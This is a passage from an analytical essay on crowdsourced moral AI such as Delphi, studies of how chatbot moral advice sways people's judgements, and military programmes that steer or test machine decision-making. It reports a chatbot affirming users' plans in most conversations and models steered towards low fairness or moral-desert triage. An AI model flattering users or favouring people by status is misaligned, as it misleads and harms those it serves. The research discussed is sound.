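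For example, suppose 80 per cent of questions are clear, and each respondent gets them right with probability 0.7. The other 20 per cent are misleading, and each respondent gets them right with probability 0.2. Respondents are still right 60 per cent of the time on average. But the majority of 101 respondents would get almost every clear question right and almost every misleading one wrong, so it would be right about 80 per cent of the time rather than 98, and increasing the number of respondents to a million would not improve this.

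We could restore independence by looking at the misleading questions separately, but the respondents are no longer competent on those. Dietrich (2008) identified this difficulty in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*. The assumptions of independence and competence are each defensible, but not together. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. The example fits this theorem, since three respondents would be right only 65 per cent of the time. The theorem is a good reason to collect more than one label per question, as long as there is a right answer and people can usually find it.

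### Who answers for the verdict

The last part of Talat and colleagues' argument concerns accountability. Crowdworkers can answer for their own judgements, but training turns those judgements into new verdicts that the workers don't control and may never hear about. The model can't answer for these verdicts because it isn't an agent. Talat and colleagues conclude that Delphi seems to speak for the people while conveniently speaking for no particular person or company.

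Suppose a housing association used such a model to screen applicants and refused a man because of how the model had rated something he once did. The crowd workers could say they had judged other cases. The developer could say it had only predicted opinion and had warned against using the output as advice. The association could say it had followed the software.

The law could settle part of this by holding the association responsible, much as an employer is still liable for unpaid wages when a spreadsheet gets them wrong. Some laws already help. Talat and colleagues mention the right to challenge certain automated decisions under the European Union's data protection rules. So a lack of accountability isn't inevitable, although it is harder to fix in some settings than others, and hardest in war.

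But making someone liable doesn't give the man a reason he can dispute. The association could tell him only that people gave similar answers to similar sentences. An advice columnist such as Dear Abby, whose column supplied some of Delphi's training data, also judges strangers, but she signs her answer, can explain it, and can print a letter from a reader who thinks it is wrong.

### Three uses of public opinion

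Some of the strongest supporters of crowdsourcing moral judgements don't want those judgements to decide anything by themselves. In *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist, Edmond Awad, who worked on the Moral Machine, and Sydney Levine, who worked on Delphi, reject the idea that whatever is popular is right. They do not think engineers should code the Moral Machine's results into cars. This position is more cautious than the voting system Awad had helped to propose. It is easier to assess if we separate three uses of crowd judgements: as evidence about opinion, as one input to a deliberation, and as a verdict to act on.

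Crowd judgements are useful evidence of opinion even if the crowd is wrong. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues argue in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* that surveys can identify what citizens expect of machines. *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem* adds that we need to understand people's moral views whether we want to accommodate or change them. Talat and colleagues accept that a model might help describe opinion, provided researchers compare it with established methods such as surveys and experiments. It would usually be better to ask people directly about a single important policy. A model's predictions are more useful when there are too many cases to ask about.

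When crowd judgements are used to inform deliberation, the people deliberating can weigh them against other considerations and reject them. Awad and Levine argue that experts may know more than the public but still don't automatically know what the public wants. Good polls are expensive, and official consultations mostly attract people with a strong interest in the outcome. Awad and Levine also point out that experts can disagree or contradict themselves. For example, Germany's commission on automated driving recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries but also prohibited offsetting victims against one another. Policymakers faced with such a conflict could use public opinion to reopen the discussion or break the tie.

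Using a predicted judgement to reopen the discussion leaves the decision with the policymakers, but using it as a tiebreaker determines the outcome whenever there is a tie. For the people affected, the prediction is then a verdict, as the kidney weights would be for a patient who misses out on a transplant. That may be acceptable if the experts have already ruled out the indefensible options and published the rule, but it needs more justification than consulting the prediction does.

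Treating crowd judgements as a verdict to act on requires an argument from what people think to what someone should do, which Delphi's developers chose not to make. One possible argument is based on fairness rather than accuracy. In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?*, Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind write that everyone affected by AI should have a say in the principles that govern it. If people have a right to a say, that right doesn't depend on how often their judgements are correct.

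However, labelling rules of thumb about blenders didn't give workers a say in how anyone would use Delphi, and most people its verdicts might affect weren't among those workers. A right to a say supports asking the people affected before adopting a rule, rather than predicting their answers.

A model could still help the woman with the brother if its output made clear whose judgements it was predicting. If she learned that most respondents would report a brother for assault but not for shoplifting, she could consider whether the difference made sense and which case was closer to hers, though she would still need her own reasons for calling the police.

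## How moral advice from a machine affects the person deciding

A decision aid leaves the choice to a person, but this protects against bad advice only if the person sometimes rejects it. The woman asking about her brother might treat a model's verdict as one opinion among several, or she might simply follow it. If she follows it against better evidence, she shows automation bias, like a driver who turns onto a closed road because the satnav routes them there. She could also discount good advice because it comes from a machine, which is called algorithm aversion.

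Most of the evidence that people are averse to moral advice from machines comes from asking them which adviser they would prefer, while the evidence that they follow such advice comes from giving them a verdict and seeing what they decide. Most of these experiments used chatbots rather than crowd-trained models such as Delphi, so they are better evidence of how people respond to a verdict than of how good Delphi's verdicts are.

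### Advice on the trolley problem

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times, two weeks after its release, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. The questions differed only in wording, but some answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. They then showed each participant one of these answers and asked them to judge a version of the trolley problem. Some participants were told that the answer came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a moral adviser.

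The effect was large in the version where the only way to stop the trolley is to push a stranger off a bridge. When ChatGPT advised pushing him, 63 per cent of people approved, compared with 25 per cent when it advised against. At least 38 per cent of these people would therefore have answered differently if they had seen the opposite advice. The figures for the supposed moral adviser were 72 and 17 per cent. Most people normally oppose pushing the stranger, so the advice in favour reversed the majority view.

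The experiment had no group that judged without advice, so it can't show how much either answer changed people's judgements. The researchers also analysed only 767 of their 1,851 recruits, the ones who correctly identified both the adviser and the advice afterwards. People who remember advice may have taken it more seriously, in which case the effect on everyone else would be smaller.

Most participants didn't notice the influence. Eighty per cent said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. But the judgements they said they would have made without it still differed between the two groups, depending on which advice they had read, which suggests that they couldn't really set it aside. Only 67 per cent thought that the other participants would have judged the same way without advice.

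The arguments ChatGPT had given for its answers might have persuaded people. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested this by repeating the bridge case with 1,269 people, some of whom received the advice without arguments.

| Named source | Argument included | Approved of pushing when advised to, % | Approved when advised not to, % |
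|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | No | 77 | 23 |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75 | 18 |
| Moral adviser | No | 78 | 19 |

Removing the arguments did not significantly change the advice's influence, although a developer might expect a bare verdict to be less influential because it gives no reasons. This is the most relevant result for a model like Delphi, which gives a bare verdict such as "it's wrong".

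Other experiments have had broadly similar results. In two studies with a total of 1,925 people, Ikeda (2024), *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found that ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's. It didn't affect every decision, and decisions based on negative emotions were especially hard to shift. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people gave obviously wrong answers after hearing others give them. Its 165 participants saw answers to moral dilemmas that contradicted accepted norms. An AI that explained its answers swayed them about as much as a human majority did.

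These were all judgements about imaginary cases. Few people have a settled view on whether to push a stranger off a bridge to save others, and nobody is harmed if they briefly adopt the chatbot's view.

### Advice about real money

An experiment with real money had a different result. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 in a live chat, some with another participant, and the rest decided alone. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

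The average donation was £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. These differences weren't statistically significant, although people rated the chatbot as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. So high trust in an adviser is weak evidence that the advice changes what people do.

This is probably because the chatbot mostly went along with people. It affirmed their plans in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. But when the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times.

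This result doesn't contradict the trolley experiments. Krügel and colleagues randomly assigned people advice for or against the sacrifice, regardless of their existing views, while Maier and colleagues let the chatbot adapt to each person. Delphi is closer to the first case because it gives a verdict without information about which answer the user wants. Users can still slant the question, as people did by adding "because it hurts no-one".

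### Preferring a human adviser

Algorithm aversion is easiest to find before people have seen any advice. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) divided 642 people into three groups and showed them dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's New York Times column. The first group read only the dilemmas, and preferred an AI adviser to a human expert 27.4 per cent of the time. The second also read labelled advice from GPT-4 and Appiah, and chose GPT-4's 46.8 per cent of the time. The third read the same advice without labels, and chose GPT-4's 53.7 per cent of the time.

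Part of the jump from 27.4 to 46.8 per cent may come from a change in the question, because the first group chose an adviser and the second chose the more useful piece of advice. The comparison between the second and third groups is better because only the labels differed. Labelling the sources made people about seven percentage points less likely to choose the AI's advice, which is a modest degree of algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

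Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and two colleagues from the Allen Institute for AI, Delphi's developer, also compared GPT-4o's advice with Appiah's. According to Scientific American, 900 people recruited online rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that the comparison covered 50 dilemmas and found no significant difference in how nuanced the advice seemed. Meincke and colleagues note that these raters didn't know the source of the advice. They also warn that some of Appiah's columns may be in GPT-4o's training data, whereas their own dilemmas all appeared after GPT-4's release.

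Ratings like these measure how good advice seems, which partly depends on how well it is written. In Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 299 US adults who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of university students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this to style. Meincke and colleagues reduced the problem by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. In their pilot study, people then rated GPT-4 and Appiah about equally useful.

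People also seem to like being told what to do. In four of the 20 dilemmas, people who had seen the AI's advice chose the AI less often than people who had seen no advice. In these cases, Appiah had given clear instructions, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

### Sharing a decision or sharing a reason

People can agree with an adviser's recommendation and reject the reason for it, or the other way round. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tried to find out which matters more. They had 121 people in the US and UK fill in a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. In one dilemma, the user can go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a work presentation. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, the replies were as follows:

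| Adviser shares the participant's | Recommendation | Reason | Chosen across all dilemmas, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reason | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31 |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It shows competence and helps your reputation | 29 |
| Reason only | Stay at home | You care for a friend better if you don't overextend yourself | 40 |

When asked which adviser they would want to consult about a similar decision, participants most often chose the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative based on what they care about.

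A simpler explanation is that many participants may have wanted to do the opposite of the "decision" in the table, which is only what their questionnaire scores implied. Suppose 40 per cent wanted to stay at home and nobody paid attention to the reasons. That 40 per cent would all choose the third adviser, the only one to recommend staying at home, and the other 60 per cent would split evenly between the first two. The result would be 30, 30 and 40 per cent, almost exactly what the researchers found.

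The first two advisers made the same recommendation for different reasons, so comparing them is the best test of whether reasons matter. Their effects differed by two percentage points, which was not significant. This fits the finding that ChatGPT's arguments added nothing to its influence in the trolley experiments. A fourth adviser that recommended staying at home for the other reason would have helped to settle the question.

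The second half of the study is more convincing. Participants considered using the same three advisers for six new tasks, such as handling an apology, screening job applicants or moderating content, and could refuse them all. They refused 12 per cent of the time when the adviser would only be consulted, but 38 per cent of the time when it would act on their behalf. The tasks were the same, so the difference probably reflects how much control people would give up. Refusals to let an adviser act were about as common for personal matters (37 per cent) as for decisions affecting other people (40 per cent).

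When participants did accept an adviser for the new tasks, they no longer favoured the one that had recommended the opposite decision. Relative to that adviser, the one that had shared both their decision and their reasons gained 13 percentage points, though neither was clearly ahead. Participants couldn't see how the advisers would handle the new tasks, so they had to rely on their earlier impressions.

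People whose values strongly favoured one side were more likely to refuse help. When asked whether an adviser could draft a reply to a friend, the third of participants with the strongest priorities refused 41 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the third with the weakest. But someone who refuses to let a machine act for them, and insists on making the final decision, could still be among those whose view of the bridge case depends on which answer ChatGPT happened to give.

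### Why moral advice is hard to check

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Researchers in this field define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Both definitions assume that somebody knows the correct answer.

People can often check factual advice later. A doctor who accepts a program's reading of a scan may see the biopsy result within a week, and can learn from it how far to trust the program. A woman who reports her brother to the police on a model's advice may find out that he went to prison, but that won't settle whether she should have reported him. She could follow the model's moral advice for years without learning whether it was any good.

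The person deciding can still check the facts the advice relies on, or ask the same question in different words. If the system gives opposite answers, at least one must be wrong. For the same reason, the bridge experiment can show over-reliance even without an agreed answer to the dilemma. Anyone who would have accepted whichever answer they were given was willing to follow at least one piece of bad advice.

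A moral verdict can also serve as an excuse. A person who feels torn about a moral choice may feel better as soon as somebody else makes it, whereas a doctor whose program misreads a scan still has a patient with cancer. Krügel and colleagues think this relief explains why arguments made no difference, and describe advice as "a cheap way to escape from a moral dilemma". This is plausible, but they inferred it from people's judgements and didn't measure relief.

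Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral?*, did ask people about responsibility. Their 428 participants played drone operators in a simulation that the researchers developed with experts from the Swiss defence department. Some delivered gas masks after a chemical accident. Others had to shoot down a terrorist's drone before it reached a football stadium, and had 30 seconds to choose where. One set of options was:

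- an 83 per cent chance of killing 34 people
- a 51 per cent chance of killing 87 people
- a 48 per cent chance of killing 92 people.

The first option has the fewest expected deaths, about 28 compared with 44 for each of the others. The third has the best chance of causing no deaths, so the choice depends on values as well as arithmetic. Each participant worked with a human expert for four decisions and an AI for another four. In some groups the expert only made recommendations, and in others its choice stood unless the participant vetoed it.

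Participants rated responsibility for the harm on a scale from 1 to 7, giving the human expert 4.39, the AI 2.64, the AI's programmer 3.69 and its seller 3.81. They held themselves about equally responsible whether the expert was a human or an AI, so the AI's advice doesn't seem to have reduced their sense of responsibility more than a human's did. Nobody decided without an expert, so the experiment can't show whether having any adviser at all reduces it.

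Participants considered the AI more capable than the human expert but less morally trustworthy. They followed the AI slightly more often by the last of the four decisions, when 38 per cent chose something other than its option, compared with 43 per cent for the human expert. It made no significant difference whether participants had to choose an option or only had to decide whether to veto the expert's. This is not automation bias, because the researchers made sure that neither expert gave clearly bad advice.

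### Cadets and civilians

Measuring automation bias requires a task with a right answer and an adviser that is sometimes wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) used such a task to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

Participants had to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person had ten attempts of seven or ten seconds. They gave an answer, usually received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The suggestion was equally likely to be right or wrong. The researchers looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the suggestion against a guide.

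Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public, but those figures include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in 8.3 per cent of rounds and the public in 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain this, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, about what guessing would give. A person who is guessing has less reason to reject advice, and the adjustment for practice scores may not fully account for this. The timing also differed, as the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, when people were more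 used to AI.

The results on algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. Only about half of the advice was correct, so these figures would mean that both groups rejected roughly nine out of ten correct suggestions. Many of these "rejections" probably came from people who already had the right answer and kept it. Both groups also changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, so there is little sign that they discounted advice because it came from a machine.

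Algorithm aversion can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew overrode the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when told that it was still being tested. In the experiment, the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' greater confidence in it as well placed, and in real life such confidence often would be. But Delphi's developers could truthfully say that they had tested it extensively, and an officer who has learned to respect testing might give its verdicts more weight, even on questions unlike any in the tests.

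Identifying aircraft is not a moral task, and a survey lacks the danger and much of the time pressure of combat. The cadets' resistance to bad advice may also depend on being able to check it, for example by looking at the aircraft's tail again. An officer whose software rates a strike as acceptable can check the location and the number of people nearby, but has no guide for checking whether their deaths would be justified.

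## Military programmes that model or measure moral judgement

The main military projects on moral judgement have mostly not used crowd-sourced labels. They take their standards from the law of war, test cases the researchers write themselves, or official lists of principles. This avoids relying on whichever crowdworkers happened to answer, but a small team then decides which judgements count as correct.

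### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the best-known early system in the late 2000s with funding from the US Army. He called it an "ethical governor", after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between a robot's decision-making software and its weapon and can block a shot.

The governor first compares the proposed shot with constraints that its designers wrote from the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force. The shot passes this check only if no constraint forbids it and at least one requires it. The governor then estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon or firing position that keeps that harm within a set limit. If it finds none, it vetoes the shot.

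Arkin's team tested the governor in simulations. One was based on a 2006 event in which US forces held their fire after a US drone found Taliban fighters gathered at a funeral in Afghanistan. In the simulation, the governor blocked the attack because the fighters were in a cemetery.

The system is top-down and uses no crowd labels. A military lawyer could read its rules and object to one, which nobody can do with Delphi. But a rule about cemeteries helps only if the drone can recognise a cemetery, although a simulation can supply that information.

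### Triage without an agreed answer

DARPA (2022) designed its In the Moment programme for decisions where rules are less helpful because experienced colleagues may disagree about what to do, such as when a medic has two badly wounded soldiers and time to treat only one. DARPA planned three and a half years of research, starting with triage, or deciding whom to treat first, in small military units.

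The programme has no agreed answer to score software against, so it measures how closely the software's choices match a human decision-maker's. DARPA wanted this "alignment score" to predict whether people would trust the software. It hired Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology to measure people's decision-maker attributes, Kitware and Parallax to build software that shares them, and CACI to run the evaluation (DARPA, 2023).

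Researchers from Kitware, Raytheon BBN and a third company published the programme's first triage dataset. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, present 62 written scenarios, each with a question and a choice of answers. The scenarios cover six attributes:

| Attribute | Scenarios | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | 3 | Following the rules even when this seems to waste time |
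| Fairness | 6 | Giving nobody priority for their group, identity or past actions |
| Risk aversion | 8 | Preferring the option with the narrower range of outcomes |
| Continuing care | 12 | Staying with current patients instead of switching to new ones |
| Moral desert | 12 | Favouring patients who behaved well or weren't to blame |
| Utilitarianism | 21 | Trying to save the most people |

Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios, and each author labelled the answers as showing a high or low value of the attribute. At least one other researcher then reviewed the labels, none of which came from crowd workers. The team chose the attributes based partly on interviews with triage experts, so practitioners influenced what the dataset measures.

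Hu and colleagues meant the labels to be obvious, but some need thought. In one scenario, six casualties reach a field hospital where a medic has one inexperienced assistant. The medic can treat three patients, who then have a high chance of survival, and leave the other three to the assistant, with a low chance. Or they can treat all six together, giving each a moderate chance. The dataset labels the first option as the risk-averse one.

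Suppose the high, moderate and low chances of survival are 90, 50 and 10 per cent. Both options save three people on average, but the number of survivors varies less with the first option (a standard deviation of about 0.7, compared with 1.2), so the label fits the definition. A medic could still reasonably think that the cautious choice is to avoid leaving three people with a 10 per cent chance.

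*DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by other researchers with funding from the programme, reports "frequent alignment errors" in the 62 scenarios. The researchers revised the scenarios, had GPT-4o write ten variations on each one, and selected the best 200 by hand.

### Steering a model with prompts

Hu and colleagues did not train a model. They wrote prompts that define an attribute and tell the model to show a high or low value of it, then counted how often the model picked the answer with the matching label. Their combined score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies for high and low targets, an average that stays low if either accuracy is low. The best results came from Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta:

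| Method | Accuracy for high targets, % | Accuracy for low targets, % | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.4 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| Steering prompt | 79.6 | 76.1 | 74.7 |
| Steering prompt and weighted self-consistency | 83.0 | 86.4 | 84.3 |

The score measures how often the model's answers match a target value, high or low, so the rise from 43.8 to 84.3 doesn't mean that the model became nearly twice as good at triage. A model that isn't given the target answers the same way in both cases, so each answer is right for one target and wrong for the other. It can't score above 50, even if every decision it makes is excellent.

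The last step in the table, weighted self-consistency, adapts a common technique in which researchers ask a model the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. Hu and colleagues also ask the question with the opposite instruction and count those answers as votes against.

For example, suppose the target is high moral desert, and the model must choose between treating a thief and treating a bystander. With the "high" prompt, it picks the bystander twice and the thief three times, so an ordinary majority vote would choose the thief. With the "low" prompt, it picks the thief all five times. Subtracting the "low" votes from the "high" votes gives the bystander 2 − 0 = 2 and the thief 3 − 5 = −2, so the system chooses the bystander.

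The method works because the subtraction cancels out the model's usual preference and leaves the effect of the instruction. Asking the steered question five times instead of once did not improve accuracy, but adding five answers to the opposite prompt did. The subtraction also lets an answer win even if the model almost always rejected it. If the model had picked the bystander once with the "high" prompt and never with the "low" prompt, the bystander would have won with one vote out of ten.

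The dataset is also small. The overall score is an average across attributes, so each of the three scenarios about protocol counts seven times as much as each of the 21 about utilitarianism.

### The thief and the bystander

The example of the thief comes from a later Kitware project. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents software for comparing steered models side by side. In the demonstration, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. The thief's injuries are more serious, so the unsteered model treats the thief first. When steered towards high moral desert, the same model treats the other person first, because that person has more "moral merit".

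The alignment score measures how well a choice matches the target attribute, not whether the choice is right. It counts the second choice as correct, but would count the first as correct if the researchers changed the target to low moral desert.

The First Geneva Convention allows medics to prioritise among wounded soldiers, including enemy soldiers, only for urgent medical reasons. A system that put a lightly wounded soldier ahead of a dying enemy because of moral merit would break that rule, but could still receive the top score for high moral desert.

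Half of the test also rewards low values. A model asked for low fairness scores well only if it favours people it has a good relationship with, members of its own group and people of high status. Not all low values are bad, however. Low moral desert mostly means going by medical need, and low protocol focus can mean making a sensible exception.

Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o, given a simple steering prompt, matched high targets 88 per cent of the time but low targets only 22 per cent. They call this gap bias, and their own method raised the figures to 90.5 and 68 per cent. This is a clear improvement in how well the model follows instructions, but the score doesn't show whether a model that missed a target refused to favour a medic's friends or misunderstood the question.

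Chen and colleagues' method has the model list the facts of a scenario, drop those it rates as having little to do with the target, and add up scores for the rest. When the researchers removed this filter, accuracy on low targets fell from 68 to 30.5 per cent, which means that much of the model's accuracy on these targets came from leaving facts out. Leaving out a patient's rank is desirable if the target is fairness, but the same step might drop the severity of the patient's injuries if the target is moral desert. The researchers acknowledge that the filter sometimes removes essential information.

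Steering does have an advantage over Delphi, whose verdicts mix many values in proportions that nobody chose. A setting called "moral desert" is visible, and a hospital or an army can ban it. But whoever controls the setting can also turn it up. Hu and colleagues raise the dual-use concern that malicious users could align models in similar ways for their own purposes. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that they have not linked their results to any clinical benefit.

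### From matching a medic to replacing one

A high alignment score matters to DARPA's ITM programme mainly because it might make people willing to let software decide. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes a planned evaluation of how much alignment contributes to this willingness. Later CACI slides by McVay, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report that alignment predicts trust and that alignment on several attributes predicts delegation.

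British military medics took part in trials of the same methods in October 2025 at bases in Colchester and Brize Norton. According to the UK government, the trials explored whether people are more likely to delegate to "someone or something" with the same attributes and priorities as themselves.

It would be unsurprising if people were more willing to delegate to software that decides as they do, but that wouldn't show that they were right to delegate. A medic who tends to favour soldiers from their own unit would presumably be comfortable with software that did the same. Trust based on similarity is a better guide if people first check that the human whom the software imitates makes good decisions. Hu and colleagues hadn't reached that stage, as they steered models towards high or low values of an attribute and left comparisons with human decision-makers to future work.

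The programme has also moved away from medicine. DARPA originally planned a second phase on triage after mass-casualty events, but Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes one that extends the work to cybersecurity, where a decision may involve a trade-off between keeping data secret and keeping a system running. In the Moment also supported *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025).

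Some attributes could transfer to these new areas, such as risk aversion to insurance, but it's hard to see what moral desert would mean for a computer server. Ravichandran and colleagues say it is unclear whether their attributes generalise, so success in triage is weak evidence that the method works elsewhere.

### ASIMOV and its limits

DARPA's ASIMOV programme develops tests for autonomous weapons, whereas In the Moment develops software that makes decisions. The name stands for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values and refers to Isaac Asimov, whose stories explore how simple laws for robots go wrong. According to The New Republic, DARPA's 2024 budget request included $5 million for the programme, with $22 million to follow in 2025.

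DARPA (2024) awarded contracts to CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales (UNSW). The contractors are to find ways to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it.

DARPA also published a list of what the programme does not do. It doesn't build weapons, develop autonomous systems or design algorithms for them. It sets standards only for weapons, not for all autonomous systems, and it isn't meant to produce qualitative benchmarks. This is a clearer statement of scope than Delphi had at its launch. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

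The programme's standard is "military operational values", which DARPA's *ASIMOV* page defines as the principles, standards or qualities that guide military personnel during operations. These values come from the armed forces, not from a crowd. A key part of the programme is following the commander's intent, meaning what the commander wants an operation to achieve. This creates a problem similar to the one with alignment scores, because a weapon can follow a commander's intent perfectly even when that intent is wrong.

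The contractors have taken different approaches. Content Engine's *CoVar Awarded DARPA Contract to Define Ethical Standards for Future Autonomous Systems* describes a plan to represent scenarios and orders as networks of linked facts and use these to calculate how difficult a scenario is. Saab plans to make scenarios harder step by step, and writes that this helps autonomous systems "learn operationally efficient and ethically aligned actions", which goes beyond testing them. A good test can always become training material, so DARPA's exclusions may limit what the contractors build without limiting what others do with the results.

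### A drone that ignored bystanders

Two papers show what such measurements could look like. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated drone that searches for targets such as a mobile radar. The paper credits DARPA without naming ASIMOV, but its authors include staff of Kitware and the simulation company Duality AI, which had announced a partnership with Kitware and CoVar on ASIMOV (Duality AI, 2025).

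They began with five principles for military AI from a Pentagon advisory board: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They broke these down into 135 things that a simulation can record, such as whether the drone detected a particular vehicle. They did not collect crowd labels either.

Each of these has an "ethical difficulty" from 0 to 100. In the example for spotting vehicles, the score is the difficulty of the easiest of four conditions (time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude). A flight through thick fog at midday in dry weather therefore counts as easy. This is deliberately cautious, because it stops a drone from earning a high rating when only one condition was hard.

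But fog makes a vehicle harder to see without making the ethical judgement harder. A gunman among children in bright sunshine could be a far harder case ethically, yet it would count as easy under these four conditions. The main experiment was better because it also varied the number of civilians and how close they were. Users can also change the difficulty tables, which makes the system adaptable but lets an organisation adjust the scale on which it rates its own drone.

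The scoring needs careful reading. Diller and colleagues give an example with three tasks of difficulty 30, 80 and 50. The score for a run is the difficulty of the easiest task that the drone passed, and "confidence" is the share of tasks it passed:

| Run | Difficulty 30 | Difficulty 80 | Difficulty 50 | Score | Confidence, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 30 | 100 |
| 2 | Fail | Pass | Pass | 50 | 67 |
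| Average | | | | 40 | 83 |

Failing the easiest task raised the drone's score from 30 to 50. Confidence fell, so readers who see both numbers can detect the failure, but a sales brochure that quoted only the score would be misleading.

In the experiment, the drone was good at recognising civilians, enemies and objects, and it usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in easy conditions. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy the drone where civilians are likely to be.

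This result is useful because it supports a specific limit on use. An average across all the tasks could have hidden the failure, much as Delphi's average hid its mistakes about genocide. The drone may have failed simply because the paper's listed conditions for engaging a target concern how confidently and consistently the drone has identified it, and none concerns bystanders.

### Letting a formula set the weights

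Measurements still have to be combined if one option is safer for troops and another is safer for civilians. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, by Akay, Tolley and Abbass of UNSW (2025), proposes doing this automatically. The US Department of Defense partly funded the work, though the paper doesn't mention ASIMOV. The researchers argue that people can't weigh every trade-off when software simulates a very large number of situations, so human judgement should come before and after the simulation.

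Akay and colleagues use formulas that weight each measurement by how much it varies across scenarios. If every hotel in a town costs the same, price can't help you choose between them. Akay and colleagues likewise reason that casualties should count for less if they are high in every scenario. This makes sense for ranking the scenarios, but not for deciding whether to fight in any of them.

In one example, an autonomous weapon faces two hypothetical scenarios. The first scores 15 for protecting friendly troops and 4 for proportionality, which concerns whether the harm is excessive for the military gain. The second scores 8 and 10 on the same criteria. A higher total means the scenario is more suitable for using the weapon.

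| Formula | Weight on protecting troops | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in the simulation | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Difference from the other attribute | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Difference from an expert's expectation | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |

The third formula reverses the ranking, and Akay and colleagues take this as a sign that human judgement is important. But the formula gives the most weight to whichever attribute departed furthest from the expert's expectation, and doesn't use the expert's view of how much proportionality matters. Proportionality would have had a weight of zero if the expert had predicted its figures perfectly.

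The method is meant for testing weapons. It uses no crowd labels, and the example is only an illustration with invented data. A short passage on other uses is more worrying, because there the method would become part of a weapon. Akay and colleagues write that an autonomous system could run such simulations itself, derive the weights and then decide whether to fire.

### Defence money and Delphi

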